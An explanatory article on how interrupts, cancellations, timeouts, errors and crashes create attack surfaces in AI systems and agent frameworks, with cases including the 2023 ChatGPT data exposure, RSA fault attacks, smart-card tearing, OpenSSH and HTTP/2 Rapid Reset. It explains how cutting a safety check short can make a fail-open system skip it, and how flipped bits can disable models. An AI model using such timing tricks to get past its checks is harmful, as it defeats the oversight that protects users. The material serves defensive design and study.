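# Interruption, cancellation and timeout paths as attack surfaces in AI systems

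## How an AI request can end early, and what it leaves behind

Interruption, cancellation and timeout paths are the parts of an AI system's code that run when work stops before it finishes because a user presses stop, a program withdraws its request, or a deadline passes. Developers mostly build and test the path on which everything completes. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider could make it misbehave. An early-exit path becomes part of the attack surface whenever it lacks a protection that the completed path has, such as checking every reply or preventing one person from receiving another's data.

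The model plays a small part in this because it only produces text. The software around it checks that text, runs tools, stores conversations and keeps logs, and an early exit can leave any of those jobs half done.

### From message to audit log

Suppose an employee at a shop types "Refund this order and email the customer" into the shop's support assistant. An input check first reads the message, perhaps looking for an attempt to talk the assistant out of its rules. This is a safety check, a program or model that judges an input, an output or an action. Many vendors sell such checks as guardrails. The model then generates a reply a few characters at a time, and many products display the characters as they arrive. An output check reads the reply. The reply also contains a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to run a program, in this case one that contacts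 the payment provider. The software runs the program, and the provider moves the money. Moving the money is an effect, meaning a change outside the program. Afterwards the software saves the exchange as history for the next message and writes an entry to the audit log, which an investigator would check if the customer complained.

The email needs a second tool call, so the model goes through the loop again. An agent framework is software that runs a model with tools in this kind of loop. A long task can take dozens of rounds.

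Any stage can end early in five ways. An interrupt happens when the user presses stop or Ctrl-C. A cancellation comes from the program that made the request and no longer needs the answer. A timeout happens when a deadline passes. An error is a failure that the running code reports, such as a malformed reply or a refused connection. In a crash, the process stops without reporting anything.

When a request ends early, one part of a system often converts one kind of ending into another before passing it on. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Its *Cancellation* (2026) requires a server to treat a client's disconnection over a web connection as a cancellation, so a dropped network link and a deliberate cancellation look the same to the server. A client whose timeout expires should also cancel the request and stop waiting, so the tool receives a cancellation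 even though the original problem was slowness.

| Exit | Input and output checks | Generation | Tool call and effect | History and audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | Text on the screen that no check has read | Half a reply | A command that runs on after the screen shows it as stopped | A call with no result beside it |
| Cancellation | A verdict that nobody collects | A reply that nobody reads | An effect that lands after the caller has given up | Finished work that no record mentions |
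| Timeout | No verdict by the deadline | A reply that arrives too late | An effect that may or may not have happened | "Timed out" beside work that finished |
| Error | A check that broke before judging | A cut-off reply, stored as whole | The first changes made, the rest missing | "Completed" beside a turn that failed |
| Crash | A verdict lost from memory | Text the user saw but nobody saved | An effect outside, with no record inside | A log that breaks off in mid-line |

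*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports tests of several of these cases on a self-built desktop agent framework. In all three runs of one test, pressing Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command immediately produced a message that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. Another command, with a three-second limit, also ran to completion after its result reported a timeout, and it held up the turn for 45 seconds. When the whole program was killed, the command died with it in all three runs, and on restart the model received a note that the outcome was unknown and needed checking. These are one builder's tests of one private program, and the timeout case was run only once, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is. They do suggest that a crash, the most abrupt of the five exits, can leave a less misleading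 record than a cancellation or a timeout.

An error can also stop work partway, without anyone cancelling it or a process dying. Many agents write short blocks of code that make several changes in a row: put an item in a cart, create an address, place the order. If the third call fails, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent sees only an error. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) searched for such blocks in 13,988 recorded runs of AppWorld, a test environment of simulated applications backed by real databases. They found 1,897 failed blocks with at least one write before the failing line, or roughly one for every seven runs. Because a write in the code may not change the data, they replayed a sample of 200 blocks, compared the database before and after each one, and confirmed a partial change in 145. The failures came from ordinary mistakes in code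 that the models wrote, not from injected faults.

### Cancellation is a request

In most modern software, cancelling a task requires its cooperation. Sethi, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Cancellation in Systems*, define a cancel as one task's deliberate, cooperative attempt to end another. The first task sets a flag. The second checks the flag at points its programmer chose, and its code determines how and when it stops. Java, C# and Go all work like this. None of them currently supports killing a task at an arbitrary point, because a task that dies in the middle of an update can leave shared data in a state that no other code expects.

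Cooperative cancellation therefore takes effect only when the running code detects the request and stops itself. It may do so late, as in one bug from the data-processing system Spark, where a task checked its cancellation flag at the top of each loop and then waited for the next item in a queue. If the queue was empty, the task could wait forever without checking again. Code may also miss the request altogether. In the messaging system Kafka, an inner function caught the cancel signal and discarded it, so the clean-up code further up the call stack never ran.

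Sethi and colleagues collected 156 cancellation bugs from 13 widely used systems. About a third arose in deciding what to cancel and when, about a quarter in delivering the cancel request to its target, and another third in carrying it out. Defective clean-up accounted for more than a fifth of all the bugs. In the database HBase, for instance, a cancelled task stopped without marking the snapshot it had been changing as invalid, so later tasks could use that snapshot and corrupt or lose data. In 27 of the 34 clean-up bugs, the leftover state was in memory, not on disk. The team thinks such bugs are under-reported because cancel code is hard to test.

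They also distinguish cancelling from handling a failure. After a component fails, people accept a reduced service or a safe shutdown. After a cancel, they expect the system to carry on as normal, perhaps with more capacity than before. This expectation is awkward because a cancelled task leaves its memory behind in a process that goes straight on to serve the next request, whereas a crash wipes the memory of the process that crashed.

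Even so, custom cancellation mechanisms are the norm. *Targeted Task Cancellation*, a paper on relieving overloaded servers by cancelling the right task, found them in 76% of 151 popular applications. It also reports that cancelling a running request safely is hard to support in general. Custom flags are where Sethi and colleagues found the bugs that make a program notice a cancellation late.

The protocols that AI tools use have kept the cooperative design. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, free its resources and send no reply. It may also ignore the message if it does not recognise the request, has already completed it, or cannot cancel it. The client should ignore any answer that arrives later. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing failures in groups of agents, notes a similar reservation in A2A, a protocol that agents use to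 hand each other tasks: the receiver attempts the cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". The protocols make these allowances because a message takes time to cross a network, and the work may be over before it arrives.

### The commit point

Whether a late stop matters depends on what the task has already done. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a study of stop controls in agent frameworks, draws the line at the commit point, after which the tool that caused an effect can no longer withdraw it by itself. An email passes this point when the tool hands the message over for delivery, and a payment when the tool sends the request that captures the money. Everything earlier is preparation, so a refund that exists only as a draft in memory disappears if the stop arrives in time. Past the commit point, a program can at best take a second action to make up for the first, such as charging the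 customer again after a refund, and for an email no such action exists.

The commit point also creates a problem for records, because the outside service and the program's own log cannot change at the same instant. If the program logs the refund before making it, a crash in between leaves a record of a refund that never happened. If it makes the refund first, the same crash leaves the refund unrecorded. *Nexus* (2026), which presents an execution system for agents, tested which designs would repeat the work by deliberately causing a crash in this gap, after an outside service had committed a stage but before the call returned to the agent.

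Joshi's framework uses the first order, logging a call with side effects before the tool starts. After a crash, it marks any call without a result as unknown, and someone still has to check whether the call took effect. A checkpoint, a saved record of progress from which a run can resume, does not show this either. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) warns that the presence of checkpointing in a framework "licenses nothing about completed effects".

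Even a broken connection can put a program in this position. Under rules the Model Context Protocol (2026) adopted in July, a broken response stream loses the request in flight, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new ID. If the first attempt had already passed its commit point, the tool receives what looks like a new request for the same refund.

### Three verdicts, and conditions that must hold on every exit

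A safety check that runs to the end returns one of two verdicts, allow or deny. If it times out, crashes or loses the caller waiting for it, there is no verdict, and the text or action hasn't been judged. Code that stores the verdict as a plain yes or no can't represent this third outcome, so the programmer has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to treat a missing verdict as either permission (failing open) or refusal (failing closed).

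Some designs give the third verdict, no answer, its own name. In the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents, a permission request can return the outcome "cancelled". Without such a name, a missing answer gets mistaken for approval or denial. Joshi lists a case in which a person's stop closed an open approval request, and the model then received the message that the action was "denied, do not retry", although nobody had denied it. That mistake is on the safe side, but it misinforms the model and may block legitimate work when the person comes back. Mistaking a missing answer for approval lets through an action that no one approved.

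An invariant is a condition that must be true whenever a step ends, however it ends. "The output check runs before the user sees the reply" is an invariant only if it also holds when the user presses stop mid-sentence, when the check times out and when the check itself breaks. Khan's invariant for cancellation and timeouts is that the run has no further effects once the caller has seen the stop. One of Joshi's invariants is that every tool call from the model has exactly one result, with stand-in results for calls that never ran. Neither invariant requires a return to the starting state. Under the strong guarantee, an operation that doesn't complete must leave the state as it was before.

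A developer has to find every exit before checking that an invariant holds at each one. Joshi counted 62 exits in the single function that runs one turn of the conversation, and put a probe in front of each. A suite of 65 scripted scenarios, written to compare different ways of running the program, passed every test but reached only 16 exits, which left the other 46 untested. A suite of 150 scripted faults, including dropped streams, refused requests and stops, reached 61.

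### How rare exits add up

Low odds per step are the usual reason for leaving such paths until later. But a run of many steps gets through whole only if every step does. Let each step have a 1% chance of being cut short, given that the run has got that far. The chance that all 20 steps of a run finish is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.82, so some abnormal exit ends about 18% of runs:

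1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

At 100 steps the figure is about 63%. People increasingly want agents for long tasks, so the exits that programmers think of as exceptional become a normal way for a run to end.

The 1% is an assumption, and it may be low for interrupts alone. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent Claude Code, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users interrupted about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%. A steady 5% rate would cut short about 64% of twenty-step runs. Real runs probably do not follow the formula closely, because people interrupt some kinds of work far more than others. In logs of one person's use over about three weeks, Joshi counted 320 completed turns, 40 that the person stopped, and eight exits by the program itself.

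Most of these exits do no harm. An interruption causes damage only if it falls in a particular gap, such as after an action takes effect but before the system records it, or after the system sends a request but before it receives the reply. Such a gap may last a few milliseconds, but a service with millions of users creates many chances for an interruption to fall in one. An interruption of this kind led ChatGPT to show some people other people's data in March 2023.

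### The ChatGPT exposure of 20 March 2023

ChatGPT's servers cached user information in Redis, an in-memory data store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. They connected to Redis through an open-source library, redis-py. In a technical account published later that week, OpenAI attributed the fault to how the library handled a cancelled request.

Opening a new connection for each query would be slow, so the library kept a pool of open connections that requests borrowed and returned. Each connection behaved like two queues, one for outgoing queries and one for incoming replies. Nothing in a reply identified the query it answered, so the library relied on order. The next reply in the queue would belong to the latest query as long as each request waited for its reply before returning the connection.

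Take two users, Anna and Ben.

1. Anna opens a page. The server borrows a connection and sends a request for her account data.
2. Something cancels the request before the server has read the reply.
3. The connection goes back into the pool. Anna's data arrives and sits there unread.
4. Ben opens a page. The server borrows the same connection, sends a request for Ben's data and reads the first reply in the queue, which is Anna's.

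Ben's own reply is now left unread on the connection. Because replies are read in order, it would go to whoever used the connection next, and the mismatch would continue until something closed the connection. The missing invariant is that a connection returns to the pool only when no reply is outstanding on it. A completed request always satisfies this, since reading the reply is its last step. Here the request was cancelled between sending and reading, and the connection returned to the pool anyway. Sethi and colleagues had described this kind of defect the year before, in which something is left over in memory and the system carries on as normal.

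Usually the mix-up did not reach Ben's screen. The leftover data was of the wrong type for the request that picked it up, so the server reported an unrecoverable error and the user had to try again. The reply looked valid only when the type happened to match. This filter was accidental, and its drawback was that most instances of the privacy failure must have looked like routine server trouble. A safety check on the model's output would not have helped, because the model had not written the data, and the data was correct but belonged to another user.

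The fault occurred only when a request was cancelled within a very narrow gap, and for a time such cancellations were evidently rare enough to escape notice. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled Redis requests, which gave each connection a small probability of returning bad data. That same day, users began to report seeing other people's conversation titles in their own sidebars (Paganini, 2023, in *OpenAI*), and the company took ChatGPT offline.

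OpenAI found that, besides titles, the bug may also have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. that Monday. This information included a subscriber's name, email address and payment address, and their credit card's type, expiry date and last four digits. The bug never exposed full card numbers. OpenAI said only that the first message of a new conversation might have been visible to someone else if both users were active at around the same time.

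The 1.2% is the share of paying subscribers active in those hours whose information may have been visible. OpenAI believed that the number whose data actually reached a stranger was extremely low, because that required one of two further events. Either a subscriber opened the "Manage my subscription" page during the window and saw another subscriber's details, or the system sent a subscription confirmation email to the wrong person. Reloading the page would clear the wrong details, but the emails had passed their commit point, and repairing the server could not recall them. OpenAI said that both events might also have happened on a small scale before 20 March, although it had not confirmed any instance.

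OpenAI sent a patch to the library's maintainers and tested the fix extensively. It added redundant checks that data returned from the cache matches the user requesting it. It also searched its logs to make sure that messages were available only to the right user, combined data from several sources to work out whom to notify, and improved its logging to confirm the leak had stopped. Finally, it enlarged and strengthened its Redis cluster to make connection errors less likely under extreme load.

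Of these, the ownership check probably prevents the widest range of failures. The library patch fixes only one way a reply can reach the wrong user, and fixing them one at a time is slow. A comment on flyingpenguin's blog post *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* objects that the first fix covered only certain commands, and that the fault still appeared with others in 4.5.3, then the latest version. Checking that the data belongs to the user who asked for it, just before the reply is delivered, works whatever caused the mix-up, including causes nobody has found yet.

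The episode was an accident, not an attack. OpenAI's engineers unintentionally increased the number of cancellations, and it was random whose cancelled request left a reply behind and who received it.

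## The case for assuming an attacker chooses when a failure happens

The ChatGPT exposure of March 2023 was an accident, but security researchers would ask what happens when someone causes the same failure on purpose, at the worst moment, as many times as needed. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, uses two imaginary computers to contrast reliability with security. A reliable program has to work on "Murphy's computer", where errors occur at random, while a secure program has to work on "Satan's computer", where errors occur when they do the most harm. Anderson coined the phrase "Satan's computer" in a paper with Roger Needham.

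The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose an interruption leaks data only if it falls in one particular gap, and a random interruption does so once in 10,000 times. An ordinary user may never see it happen. Someone who deliberately interrupts 10,000 requests has about a 63% chance of hitting the gap at least once:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker who can choose when an interruption happens needs fewer attempts to trigger a timing-dependent fault than someone relying on chance. The fault can therefore occur more often under attack than in ordinary use, but a developer who ranks bugs by how often users report them will rank it near the bottom.

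### How one wrong signature reveals a key

The clearest case comes from cryptography. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. In RSA, a widely used signature system, the public key includes a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret key, so RSA relies on nobody being able to find them when N is hundreds of digits long.

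To sign a message m, the signer raises it to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by N. To check the signature, anyone can raise it to a public power e and see whether the remainder is m. Most implementations make signing about four times as fast by doing the calculation twice with smaller numbers, once for each prime factor of N, and combining the two results with the Chinese remainder theorem.

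*On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) showed that if an error spoils one half of the shortcut's calculation and leaves the other half intact, the faulty signature and a correct signature of the same message together reveal the primes. *Memo on RSA signature generation in the presence of faults* (Lenstra, 1996), which built on those results before they appeared in print, showed that the faulty signature and the message are enough.

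A textbook example uses the primes 5 and 11, which are small enough to do the arithmetic by hand. Their product is N = 55, the public exponent is e = 3, and the message is m = 2.

| | Correct signature | Faulty signature |
|---|---|---|
| Half for the prime 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Half for the prime 11 | 7 | 8 (the error) |
| Combined signature | 18 | 8 |
| Signature cubed, minus the message | 5,830 | 510 |
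| Greatest common divisor with 55 | 55 | 5 |

Cubing the correct signature and subtracting the message gives a multiple of both primes, so its greatest common divisor with 55 is 55, which everyone knew already. The faulty signature is still right for the prime 5 and wrong for the prime 11. Cubing it and subtracting the message gives a multiple of 5 only:

gcd(8³ − 2, 55) = gcd(510, 55) = 5

Dividing 55 by 5 gives 11, and with both primes an attacker can compute the secret power (here 27) and sign anything in the owner's name. Real keys differ only in size, and a computer can find the greatest common divisor of two very large numbers almost instantly. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) point out in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, the expanded version of their paper, that neither the kind nor the number of errors matters, provided they all fall in one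 half. The attack works because the result is partly right. If both halves had been wrong, the greatest common divisor would usually have been 1, and the attacker would have learned nothing.

Boneh and his co-authors described the attack as theoretical because they knew of no published physical experiments. In 2023 Ryan, He and colleagues showed in *Passive SSH key compromise via lattices* that an eavesdropper could recover keys in a similar way without causing any errors. Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote machines, and servers sign part of each new connection to prove their identity. Researchers had believed SSH was safe from this attack because Lenstra's formula needs the whole message, and the signed data includes a shared secret that an eavesdropper doesn't have. The team found an efficient way around that obstacle for the signature settings most common in SSH, and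 they recovered 189 keys by watching real internet traffic. According to Schneier on Security's *New SSH Vulnerability* (2023), about one in a million of the roughly one billion RSA signatures they examined exposed the server's key.

Nobody chose when those errors happened. The result supports the security researchers' conclusion that a one-in-a-million fault can be worth defending against, but it weakens their emphasis on timing, because an attacker who can observe enough traffic can wait for a fault to happen.

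### Verify before release

Boneh and colleagues write that the simplest defence is for the device to check every result before releasing it. In the example, the device would cube its signature of 8 to get 512, divide by 55, find a remainder of 17 instead of 2, and withhold the signature. This takes very little computation when the public power is as small as 3. For larger powers, the cryptographer Adi Shamir suggested carrying a small random number through both halves of the calculation and comparing the remainders they leave, which also adds almost no computation. In 2023, more than 25 years after the original attack, Ryan's team recommended the same rule to Cisco, Zyxel and the other makers of the devices whose keys the team had recovered.

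If a program can end early, verification before release has to cover every exit. A step that is cancelled or times out must discard any unchecked result or withhold it until it passes the check.

Checking the result is not always enough. Boneh and colleagues also studied identification protocols, in which a device proves who it is over several rounds and keeps a secret random number in memory between them. If a bit of that number flips while the device waits for the other side's next message, the device calculates correctly from a wrong input, so a check of the calculation passes. In one of the protocols, around ten such runs can give away the key. The remedy is to protect the stored state as well, with extra bits that reveal a change. The ChatGPT fault was also in stored state.

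One objection to the rule is that the check only gives the attacker a second target. The check is also code, usually a comparison followed by a decision, and an attacker who can disturb the signing can try to disturb the comparison. If the processor skips the comparison, the faulty signature goes out unchecked.

Chip designers have two main defenses. One is redundancy, which means checking twice, preferably by different methods, so that a single fault can't defeat both checks. If a fault gets past each check 1% of the time and the checks fail independently, it gets past both one time in 10,000. But independence is hard to achieve. Two software checks that depend on the same overloaded server will probably time out together.

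The other reply is to fail closed. The program refuses by default, and only a check that runs to the end and succeeds can change that, so skipping the check leaves the refusal in place. Some chips also store permission as a long pattern of bits instead of a single 1, so that one flipped bit cannot turn a refusal into permission. Failing closed is the better reply to skipped checks because it does not depend on estimating the attacker's odds. It still leaves the release step exposed, and designers of secure chips generally use both replies.

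### Smart cards and the order of writes

A bank or travel card usually has no battery and draws power from the reader, so the holder can interrupt any operation by pulling the card away. Engineers call this tearing. Unlike a random hardware fault, a tear can be deliberate. It needs no skill or equipment, and card designers have had to assume from the beginning that customers will do it, both by accident and on purpose.

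Suppose a travel card has to lower its balance and store a ticket. If the power fails between the two writes, the card could have the lower balance but no ticket, or the ticket but the original balance. To prevent this, card software can write the new values to a spare area first and then change one small marker that makes the spare area the valid one. After a power failure, the card starts up with the old values if the marker had not yet changed, and with the new ones if it had. Losing power while writing the marker could leave it unreadable, so designers add checksums or keep several copies of it.

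PIN checks need a different order. A card typically locks after a few wrong guesses. If it compared the PIN first and recorded the failed guess afterwards, a thief could cut the power between those steps each time and try all 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. The safe order is to deduct one of the allowed guesses, compare the PIN, and restore the count only if the PIN was correct. A thief who cuts the power then loses a guess, as does an honest customer who pulls the card out too soon.

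The guess counter must also stay out of any mechanism that restores old values after a tear. Restoring the previous state is usually the cautious response to an interruption, but restoring the counter would give the thief the guess back and so remove the limit on guesses. Java Card, a common platform for smart-card programs, keeps PIN-try updates out of its transactions for this reason.

### The OpenSSH login timeout

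OpenSSH, a widely used SSH server, closes a new connection if the user does not log in within a set time, 120 seconds by default. When the time runs out, the operating system interrupts the server process at whatever point it has reached and runs a short piece of clean-up code.

That clean-up code contained the flaw CVE-2024-6387, which Benatto (2024) explains in *CVE-2024-6387 openssh*, a report for the software company Red Hat. The code called functions, including one that writes to the system log, that are not safe to run at an arbitrary moment. If the timeout occurred while the main code was halfway through updating its memory, a logging function could use that memory in its half-changed state. Anyone could trigger the timeout without a password by connecting and failing to log in.

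According to OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), the notice that accompanied the repair, the flaw might let an attacker run any program with full administrator rights. Qualys, the security firm that discovered the flaw, had demonstrated this on 32-bit Linux systems. Under laboratory conditions, the attack took six to eight hours on average, with as many continuous connections as the server would accept. OpenSSH's developers believed that 64-bit systems were also at risk, though nobody had shown it at the time. Routine testing would almost never hit a gap that takes hours of deliberate effort to reach.

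Mark Dowd had reported the same flaw in 2006, and OpenSSH's developers had fixed it. In October 2020, a revision of the logging code accidentally removed the line that kept unsafe logging out of the timeout path, and the mistake remained in released versions until July 2024. A change to ordinary code such as logging can therefore remove an exit path's protection without anyone noticing in normal use.

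Miller (2024), an OpenSSH developer, posted a minimal fix that makes the timeout code skip its log entry and exit immediately on systems where logging at that moment is unsafe. He also noted that administrators could avoid the flaw by switching off the login timer, but that this would make it much easier to put the server out of action, presumably because connections that never log in could then hold their places indefinitely.

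Version 9.8 also made the server temporarily refuse addresses that repeatedly connect without completing a login, or whose behaviour crashes it. This reduces the number of tries an attacker gets, which matters when each try has a small chance of success, but it would not close a gap in a timeout path.

### Cancelled web requests that keep running

HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that browsers use to request web pages, lets one connection carry many requests at once, each in its own stream. A server can limit how many streams a client has open, and either side can cancel a stream at any time by sending a reset.

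According to the vulnerability coordinators at CERT/CC, many server implementations keep processing a cancelled request and compute the response, then don't send it. The stream stops counting towards the limit as soon as the client cancels it, even though the work continues. A client that keeps opening and cancelling requests can therefore give a server far more work than the limit should allow. Each cancellation is a legitimate message, so a single one doesn't look like an attack.

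Attackers began using this method, called Rapid Reset, in August 2023. *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (Kiner and April, 2023) reports an attack that peaked at 398 million requests a second, compared with 46 million in the largest attack of the previous year. The 2023 attack lasted two minutes and generated more requests than Wikipedia had article views in all of September 2023. Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) reports a peak of 201 million requests a second from a network of only about 20,000 machines. Google and Cloudflare have large networks built to absorb such traffic, and Google's services were largely unaffected. Smaller operators had to rely more on the patches that followed a joint industry effort.

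In August 2025 researchers at Tel Aviv University disclosed MadeYouReset, a variant of Rapid Reset in which the server sends the resets. HTTP/2 requires a server to reset a stream after certain errors, so a client can provoke a cancellation by causing one of those errors. The variant got around some of the earlier fixes. The makers of Varnish, a web cache, had responded to Rapid Reset by limiting how often a client could reset streams, and Varnish Cache's *VSV00017 Varnish HTTP/2 Made You Reset Attack* (2025) acknowledges that MadeYouReset bypassed this limit.

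Other repairs still worked. The developers of the Go programming language had capped the number of requests their server handles at once, put the rest in a queue, and closed connections whose queue grew too long. They told CERT/CC that it therefore made no difference who sent the reset. The makers of lighttpd, another web server, said theirs was not directly vulnerable because it stops working on a request when the stream resets. In the Cloudflare post *MadeYouReset*, Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that defences added in 2023 had already given most major implementations substantial protection.

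The durable fixes all count a request towards the limit until the work for it has stopped. A limit on resets counts only the messages of one known attack, so an attacker can evade it by finding another way to cause a cancellation. The HTTP working group called MadeYouReset an implementation issue rather than a protocol flaw. That seems fair, since some servers handled the same protocol safely. But so many independent teams made the same mistake that developers of other cancellable systems should expect to make it too.

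An AI service that marks a cancelled request as finished while the model is still generating would have the same gap. Each abandoned request could also use far more computing time than a request for an ordinary web page, so an attacker might need far fewer of them.

### Flipped bits in neural networks

Memory faults allow a direct comparison between chance and choice, because researchers can flip bits at random or select them. A neural network consists largely of numerical weights stored as bits. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a paper on defending language models, tested random damage on OPT-125M, a small model, by flipping about three in every 10,000 of the eligible bits in its weights. This ruined the model's output in 26 of 500 trials (5.2%), while most of the other trials left performance close to normal. In some of the failures, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse.

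Flipping selected bits does much more damage. *BitFlipScope*, a 2025 paper on finding and repairing such faults, cites an attack in which three flips cut an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy from 67.3% to zero. The two experiments used different models and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, thousands of random flips usually did little harm to one model, while three chosen flips disabled another more than sixty times larger.

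An attacker who has chosen which bits to flip still needs a way to change them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory so rapidly that it flips bits in neighbouring memory it has no right to change. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate this on a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The researchers had left error correction off, and Nvidia, the chip's maker, recommended switching it on.

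That defence lasted about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as the earlier attack and gained administrator rights on a machine with error correction enabled. Part of the weakness is timing. The hardware can detect a double error but not correct it, so it stops the processor, but only after about ten milliseconds. During that interval, programs can go on using the corrupted data.

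The refusal is useful to an attacker too, because anyone who can cause a fault can trigger a defence that stops everything when it finds one. On the card the team tested with error correction enabled, their attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error made the processor unusable until a reset, and recovery in a cloud service can take up to 20 minutes. Nvidia issued a new security notice in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

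Two later results extend the range of possible damage. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) shows that flipped bits can make some language models generate text endlessly, so a memory fault can become a timeout or an exhausted budget. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flipping bits selected on a language model also reduces the accuracy of image-and-text models built on it to half its original level or less. An attacker could therefore study a freely available model and apply the results to a product that contains it.

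The practical risk is narrower than it appears from these figures. Both Rowhammer teams assumed an attacker who can already run programs on the same graphics processor as the victim, and their experiments do not estimate how many attackers have that access. Both teams tested workstation cards, while many of the largest AI services use server processors with a different type of memory.

### How far the comparison holds for AI systems

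The RSA attack does not show that every interrupted AI request endangers a secret. The attack works because a half-wrong signature has an exact mathematical relation to the secret primes. A timeout does not corrupt arithmetic, and stopping a model in mid-sentence normally produces a shorter text, which has no such relation to anything secret.

The skipped check and the early release do carry over to AI systems. A glitch that makes a chip skip a comparison and a deadline that expires before a safety check finishes both leave the surrounding program without a verdict. If the program fails open, it proceeds in either case. The ordering rule from smart cards also carries over. A service that limits failed attempts or spending can deduct from the allowance before it acts, so that an interruption cannot restore the allowance.

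The checks themselves are less alike. Verifying an RSA signature is quick and gives an exact answer. A safety check on a model's reply is a judgement, often made by another model, which takes time and is sometimes wrong. Verifying before release therefore takes longer in an AI system and achieves less, because a harmful reply can pass a check that ran without error. Even so, a missing verdict gives no information about whether the reply is safe.

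It also matters who the interruption harms. A user who cancels a request usually loses only their own answer. An attacker gains when the request leaves something behind in a shared resource, as with the overloaded web servers, or when the skipped check was there to restrain that same user, as with the thief and the PIN. Both situations arise in AI services, which serve many people from the same machines and use many of their checks to stop users from obtaining or doing something. The cases here don't establish how much control outsiders have over when and how working agents exit, which would have to be measured.

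An attacker can cause a failure more cheaply in an AI system than in a smart card. Boneh and colleagues thought that inducing useful faults in a card would probably cost more than it gained, since most cards have sensors that detect tampering. Pressing stop, closing a connection or submitting a request that takes too long needs no laboratory, and an AI service has to allow all three because honest users do them every day.

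## What to do when a safety check gives no answer: continue or stop

If a program fails open, someone can get past its safety check by cutting the check short. Failing closed prevents this, but several widely used AI products fail open by default, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so.

### The case for continuing

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant when a parcel will arrive. The model writes a correct answer, but the server that runs the output check is down, so the system withholds an answer that would have harmed nobody. Nearly all requests to such a service are harmless, so nearly all the refusals a broken check causes are mistakes.

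Requiring a safety check to answer before a service can continue adds another way for the service to fail. If the model and the check are each available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both are up about 99.8% of the time, so the check roughly doubles the downtime. The problem is worse for agents, because many of them consult a check before every action. If the check fails to answer 0.1% of the time, about 5% of fifty-action runs will get no answer at least once. Failing closed interrupts all of those runs, and an interruption can itself cause harm, such as when an agent issues a refund but doesn't send the email that explains it.

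The check is also seldom the only protection. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests. Microsoft runs prompts and replies on its Azure cloud service through a content filter and separately monitors use of the service for signs of abuse. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can attach hooks, which are small programs that run at set points, such as before each tool call, and can block the next action. If a hook breaks and gives no decision, that does not count as approval, and the action normally still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules, which may refuse it or ask the user.

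How much the other layers help while a check is down depends on whether they fail independently. If the model refuses nine in ten harmful requests on its own, losing the check for a while does a tenth of the damage it would do if the model refused none. But operators add checks largely for cases in which someone has already persuaded the model to comply, and in those cases the model's training has already failed.

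A third reason is that the system can notify the application when content hasn't been filtered. According to Microsoft's documentation as of November 2025, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The reply has the normal success code but contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error.

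This leaves the decision to the application, which may have context that a general-purpose filter lacks. A homework helper for children could withhold an unfiltered reply, while a tool that summarises server logs for engineers could show it. But developers have to know about the error object and write code to check for it. In Microsoft's example, an unfiltered reply is identical to one that passed the filter apart from the error object, so an application that reads only the text will treat the two alike.

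### The case for stopping

The classic argument for refusal is the principle of fail-safe defaults, one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Under this principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, the system denies access by default and identifies the conditions for granting it.

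Their reasoning depends on which mistakes people notice. When a mechanism must find grounds to permit access, a mistake tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains. A mechanism that must find grounds to refuse access tends to fail by letting in someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in ordinary use. The same applies when an AI service's safety check crashes. If the service fails closed, the support team will probably hear about it within minutes. If it fails open, replies keep arriving, and the operator may not learn of the crash until it has led to harm.

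Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The principle therefore doesn't allow a system to skip a check because it is in an unusual state.

They also describe compromise recording, which is close to Microsoft's visible error. A system that uses it reliably records a breach instead of preventing it. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but the damage will show. They note that computer systems rarely use this approach because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the breach. Microsoft's error object partly avoids this problem because it arrives with the reply, so the application can read it before doing anything else. The error object helps little, though, if the application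 logs the error and sends the email anyway.

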